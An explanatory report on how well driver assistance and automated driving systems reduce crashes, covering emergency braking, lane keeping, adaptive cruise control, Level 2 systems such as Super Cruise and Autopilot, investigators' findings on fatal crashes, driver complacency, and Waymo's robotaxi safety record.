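The clearest gains come from automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is close. PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and eleven carmakers, combined equipment records for 98 million cars with police reports from 16 states for its 2025 study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes*.

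The analysts did not know how far each car had been driven, so they used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a yardstick. Emergency braking should not affect those, but people who drive more will have more of them. In an invented example, cars without emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and get hit from behind 1,000 times. Cars with it run into the vehicle ahead 500 times and get hit 1,000 times. The reduction is then

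1 − (500 ÷ 1,000) / (1,000 ÷ 1,000) = 50 percent

The real figures also allow for such things as the driver's age and the weather.

| Equipment | Crashes counted | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, moderate or worse injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Lane departure warning only | Running off the road alone | Not significant | Not significant |
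| Warning and lane keeping assist | Running off the road alone | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Warning, lane keeping assist and lane centering | Running off the road alone | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Lane keeping, which owners in several surveys trusted less than ACC, prevents far fewer crashes than emergency braking. Still, cars with it ran off the road a little less often than cars without it, so the crash record does not support the view of the 37.0 percent of lane keeping owners in the 2020 survey who felt it compromised their safety most or all of the time. Adding lane centering made no clear difference. Crashes in which a car is hit from behind are also a poorer basis for comparison here, because they tend to happen on different roads from the fast rural ones where cars run off. Many drivers switch lane features off, which would make the features look less effective than they are when in use.

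### Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation

Cars with ACC usually have emergency braking too, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two before crediting ACC with any benefit. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) tried this in 2021 with insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. IIHS (2024) summarized the results for claims over damage to other people's vehicles and property.

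| Equipment | Nissan | BMW and Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% fewer claims | 13% fewer claims |
| The same plus ACC | No added benefit | 25% fewer claims |
| The same plus ACC and lane centering | No added benefit | No further significant benefit |

The BMW figure is the best crash evidence for ACC, since it suggests that ACC nearly doubled the reduction. But Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that BMW had fitted better emergency braking to the cars with ACC. That system used a camera as well as radar and, on some models, worked at any speed, while the radar-only version stopped working above 35 mph. The extra 12 points could come from ACC, the better emergency braking or both.

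Another weakness of insurance claims is that they include many parking lot scrapes that no motorway feature could prevent. Cicchino therefore used police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and counted only rear-end and lane departure crashes on motorways. She divided the number of crashes by miles driven, taken from odometer readings, and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

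Rogues with emergency braking had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues without it. The rate was another 10 percent lower in Rogues that also had adaptive cruise control, but the margin of error ran from 31 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so adaptive cruise control could be helping, having no effect, or doing slight harm.

Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, did better. Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Drivers rarely use such systems on those roads, and lane centering works there only when the car is following another vehicle.

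| Rogues with ProPILOT Assist compared with | Motorways | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rogues with emergency braking only (rear-end crashes) | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Rogues with lane keeping only (lane departures) | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The apparent benefit was at least as large where drivers could hardly have been using the system, so something else probably explains much of it. Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, and their advantage in lane departures was greatest in the dark. Headlights explain the difference in rear-end crashes less well, because the vehicle ahead has its own lights. Drivers who paid for the option may also have been more careful.

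For BMW, Cicchino examined only lane departures so that the difference in brakes would not affect the comparison. Their rate was 11 percent lower in cars with partial automation than in cars with lane keeping alone, but this was not statistically significant. She found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats".

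The check on slower roads is less conclusive than it looks, because Cicchino had only each car's total mileage and could not split it by type of road. Suppose, with invented figures, that ProPILOT owners did 60 percent of their driving on motorways and other owners 40 percent, and that both groups had the same crash rate per mile on each type of road. For the same total mileage, ProPILOT owners would have 50 percent more motorway crashes and a third fewer crashes on slower roads. Such a difference in where people drive could hide a real benefit on motorways and create a false one on slower roads.

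Partial automation also has limited opportunity to reduce crashes. Cicchino notes that only 6 percent of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were the kinds it might prevent on interstates, and most drivers leave it off for most of their motorway miles. If a system is on for 18 percent of those miles and halves the crashes during that time, the overall rate falls by only 9 percent, which is too small for a study of this size to detect. The cars were also early versions, and newer ones may do better.

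Owners who feel uneasy may be noticing real faults in ACC or partial automation, as the road trials suggest, but those faults have not led to a measurable rise in crashes across whole fleets.

### Less hard braking with the systems on

In *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues at the University of Michigan and General Motors used data sent by the cars to follow 2,642 Cadillacs with Super Cruise for 14 months from February 2020. They compared driving with Super Cruise on with driving by hand or with ACC, on the same roads at about the same time of day. Braking harder than 2.6 m/s² was 1.7 times as likely without Super Cruise.

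With ACC alone, the odds of braking that hard on motorways were also lower than in manual driving, by 27 to 41 percent in sedans, trucks and SUVs. Late and hard braking made drivers feel at risk in the simulator experiments, so this is evidence that ACC removes some frightening moments.

But drivers choose when to use these systems, and they chose light traffic. LeBlanc and colleagues adjusted for how freely traffic was moving, but their data did not include the distance to other vehicles. They also compared only stretches on which Super Cruise stayed on throughout. If a driver saw trouble and took over to brake, that stretch would be left out, which makes the system look safer than it is.

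LeBlanc and colleagues looked separately at the five seconds after Super Cruise switched off. When the car had asked the driver to take over, away from an exit and for reasons other than inattention, the odds of braking harder than 2.6 m/s² were about 2.2 times what ordinary braking patterns would predict. The data do not show whether the driver or the car was braking. So a driver could have calmer journeys overall and still remember a few abrupt handovers.

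A second study, *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues), covered 5,829 newer cars. With Super Cruise, hard braking was 37 percent less frequent in mostly free-flowing traffic and 22 percent less frequent when traffic flowed freely half the time, and drivers changed lanes 54 to 75 percent less often.

None of the cars sent an automatic crash notification in 2.8 million miles with Super Cruise on, but the true rate of notifications could still be as high as about one per million miles. In the first study, the comparison cars without Super Cruise also sent none on the same kinds of road.

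### Why the Mazda results cannot settle the matter

Newer insurance claims data look better for driver assistance as a whole. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), Mazdas with only emergency braking and collision warning had 13 percent fewer claims for damage to others, and those with the fullest set of features had 39 percent fewer. The full set included ACC, which might account for part of the improvement.

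HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), the bulletin behind the announcement, explains why that is impossible. Nearly every Mazda with ACC also had lane departure warning and high-beam assist, so HLDI dropped the few cars that had only one or two of the three. Comparing cars that have the basic set of features with cars that have the next set up therefore measures the combined effect of all three. If claims were a hypothetical 5 percent lower with the larger set, ACC might have caused all of that difference or none of it.

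Mazda also improved its emergency braking as it added features, so the fuller feature sets include better emergency braking. Insurers did not tell HLDI what kind of crash led to each claim, so HLDI could not isolate rear-end collisions, where ACC should matter most. IIHS attributes the biggest added gains to emergency braking that detects pedestrians and to automatic braking in reverse, which prevents parking lot damage.

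### What happened in near-crashes

Cameras in ordinary people's cars can record whether a system was on and what the driver was doing, which insurance claims don't show. Le Page and colleagues cited one such study, Kim, Song and Doerzaph's *Real-World Use of Automated Driving Systems and their Safety Consequences* (2020), to support their conclusion about design and training. The study's full results are less damning than its headline percentages.

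Kim and colleagues used a year of recordings from 44 drivers around Washington, DC, whose own cars had ACC and in most cases a lane feature. They found 235 crashes and near-crashes. At least one system was on in 47 of them (20 percent), and all seven crashes happened in manual driving. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich had earlier analyzed 30 of the drivers and found the systems on for about 24 percent of driving time, so there is no sign that the systems made crashes and near-crashes more frequent. However, drivers use the systems mostly in easy conditions, where such events should be rarer anyway.

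The 47 events, all near-crashes, divide as follows.

| What the system did | Driver using it as intended | Driver misusing it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned the driver or acted | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Nothing, because the driver had switched it off | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Nothing, because it was not built for that threat | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Nothing, although it should have reacted | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | 20 | 27 | 47 |

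In 24 of the 27 events behind the 57 percent misuse figure (the middle column), the driver was doing something else, such as using a phone, at some point in the five seconds before the event. But drivers were doing something else almost as often in manual driving, in 43.6 percent of events compared with 51 percent with a system on. Much of the misuse is therefore ordinary distraction, which counts as misuse because the manual forbids it. Drivers had their hands off the wheel in 10.6 percent of events with a system on and 3.2 percent in manual driving, but the 10.6 percent represents only five events.

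The six silent failures are the 13 percent that Le Page and colleagues quoted. In all 20 events in the second row, another vehicle was cutting in and the driver switched off ACC to deal with it, apparently because ACC did not react to a vehicle still moving across from the next lane. Weak braking for vehicles cutting in was also the drivers' most common complaint about ACC, reported by 23 percent of them. A reasonable person would say that ACC had compromised their safety in these events, even though the driver avoided a collision every time.

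Engineers could make ACC respond sooner when another vehicle cuts in, and instructors could teach drivers not to expect its help. Kim and colleagues say the car's displays and manual could both make ACC's limits clearer. They call their findings preliminary because they are based on only 47 events.

*Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions* (NHTSA, 2018) recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and found no statistical link between how often these happened and which features were on. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 15,659 clips of drivers taking over from assistance systems in cars of 22 brands, and classed 285 of them, or 1.8 percent, as safety-critical. At that rate, a frequent user will eventually have a safety-critical takeover.

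### How investigators divide the blame

Official investigators look at single crashes, usually fatal ones, in far more detail. Their findings cannot show how common a problem is, but they do have to decide what caused the crash. In the United States, two agencies do this differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) names probable causes and makes recommendations, while NHTSA decides whether a car has a defect and can require a recall.

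In May 2016 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on hit a truck crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Kim and colleagues note that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel, although the manual required them there. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. That September the NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for inattention caused by relying too much on the automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing cause, because the system had let the driver disengage for long periods. The board also thought the driver had not understood the system's limits.

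In a fatal 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered the car out of its lane toward a barrier. The NTSB listed the system's limitations first among the causes, followed by the failure to respond of a driver who was probably distracted by a phone game. It also faulted Tesla's driver monitoring for making that inattention easier.

NHTSA later moved closer to the NTSB's view. It opened a new investigation of Autopilot in 2021 and concluded in 2024 that the car did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use the system. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls through a software update, and NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the update was enough. The agency accepted that drivers had been inattentive but still treated inattention as something Tesla had to design for.

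In early 2024, Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at night in two fatal crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania. When NHTSA expanded its investigation in January 2025, it reported that Ford had designed the cars' adaptive cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or more, to avoid braking for false detections. This design spares drivers needless braking that would make them uneasy, but they must notice the rare real obstacle themselves.

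By July 2026 regulators elsewhere were also looking at design. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), a Reuters report, says a Swedish transport authority opposed Europe-wide approval of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. Chinese regulators were considering tighter oversight after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car.

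The same article reports a survey in which more of the blame falls on drivers. Economist Enterprise asked more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries about road safety. Thirty percent named people's misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. Some respondents work for manufacturers and may prefer to blame users, and the brake maker Brembo paid for the survey. If advertising misleads drivers, the companies that sell the cars cause part of what the specialists call misuse.

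### When a better system makes drivers feel too safe

The drivers in these fatal crashes do not seem to have felt uneasy enough. Researchers call it complacency when people stop checking a system because it usually works. Mueller and colleagues describe research in which drivers often used partial automation to help them do other things once they were familiar with it. Cicchino cites evidence, including a 2021 paper by Dunn and colleagues, that drivers look away from the road more often and for longer with the systems on. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 49 percent of drivers felt more comfortable doing something else when ACC was on.

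Improving a system can therefore make it more dangerous for a while. As an invented example, suppose that a mediocre system needs the driver to step in once every 10 miles, and that an alert driver misses one such moment in 10,000, which gives one uncorrected failure every 100,000 miles. A better system needs help only once every 1,000 miles, but its relaxed driver misses one moment in 50, which gives one uncorrected failure every 50,000 miles. Uncorrected failures are now twice as frequent, even though the system needs help a hundred times less often. In general, a better system makes the car safer only if it reduces failures by a larger factor than it increases the driver's chance of missing one.

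Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, which draws on New York Times reporting from September 2026, describes a crash involving Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers. Shanahan had used Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" for years. He bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing that the system was on, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. He broke several bones. He later said that at 20 miles an hour on autopilot he had had "zero worries". Mode confusion and complacency were enough to cause the crash without any failure of the automation.

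In the 2020 survey, a driver like this would probably have said that the system "never" compromised his safety. The fleet studies found no rise in crashes from partial automation, though they were too small to rule out a modest one. The systems' benefits may roughly offset the harm from complacency.

### Driverless taxis and the public's unease

With robotaxis, the mismatch is reversed, and people feel less safe than the record suggests they should. IIHS, which had been doubtful about partial automation, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They also had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety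 bar* (2026).

Crashes of driverless cars are hard to compare with those of human drivers because companies must report incidents that a private driver would ignore, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot (Carrier Management, 2026). For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of the crashes involving highly automated vehicles, including those with a person at the wheel, met or might have met that test. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into them 40 percent less often.

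ConsumerAffairs' *Waymos driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) lists crash rates for Waymo's cars that were 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The study compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a Waymo study by Kusano and colleagues of the company's first 7.1 million miles, in which crashes with any reported injury were 80 percent less frequent than for human drivers. In a follow-up over 56.7 million miles, they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. IIHS and Waymo used different methods but reached nearly the same figure for injury crashes, so Waymo's interest in the outcome is unlikely to explain the result.

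While Waymo was building this record, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found drivers becoming less comfortable with the idea of riding in a fully automated taxi. GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, argues in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or a perceived lack of safety.

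The public's discomfort may be reasonable. The foundation asked about fully automated taxis in general, and few respondents can have ridden in one. Waymo's record covers one company in a handful of cities. People might also accept that robotaxis rarely hurt anyone and still dislike a car that drives past a stopped school bus or has no driver to appeal to. Even so, the gap between the public's comfort and Waymo's record shows that people can feel less safe while measured safety is high.
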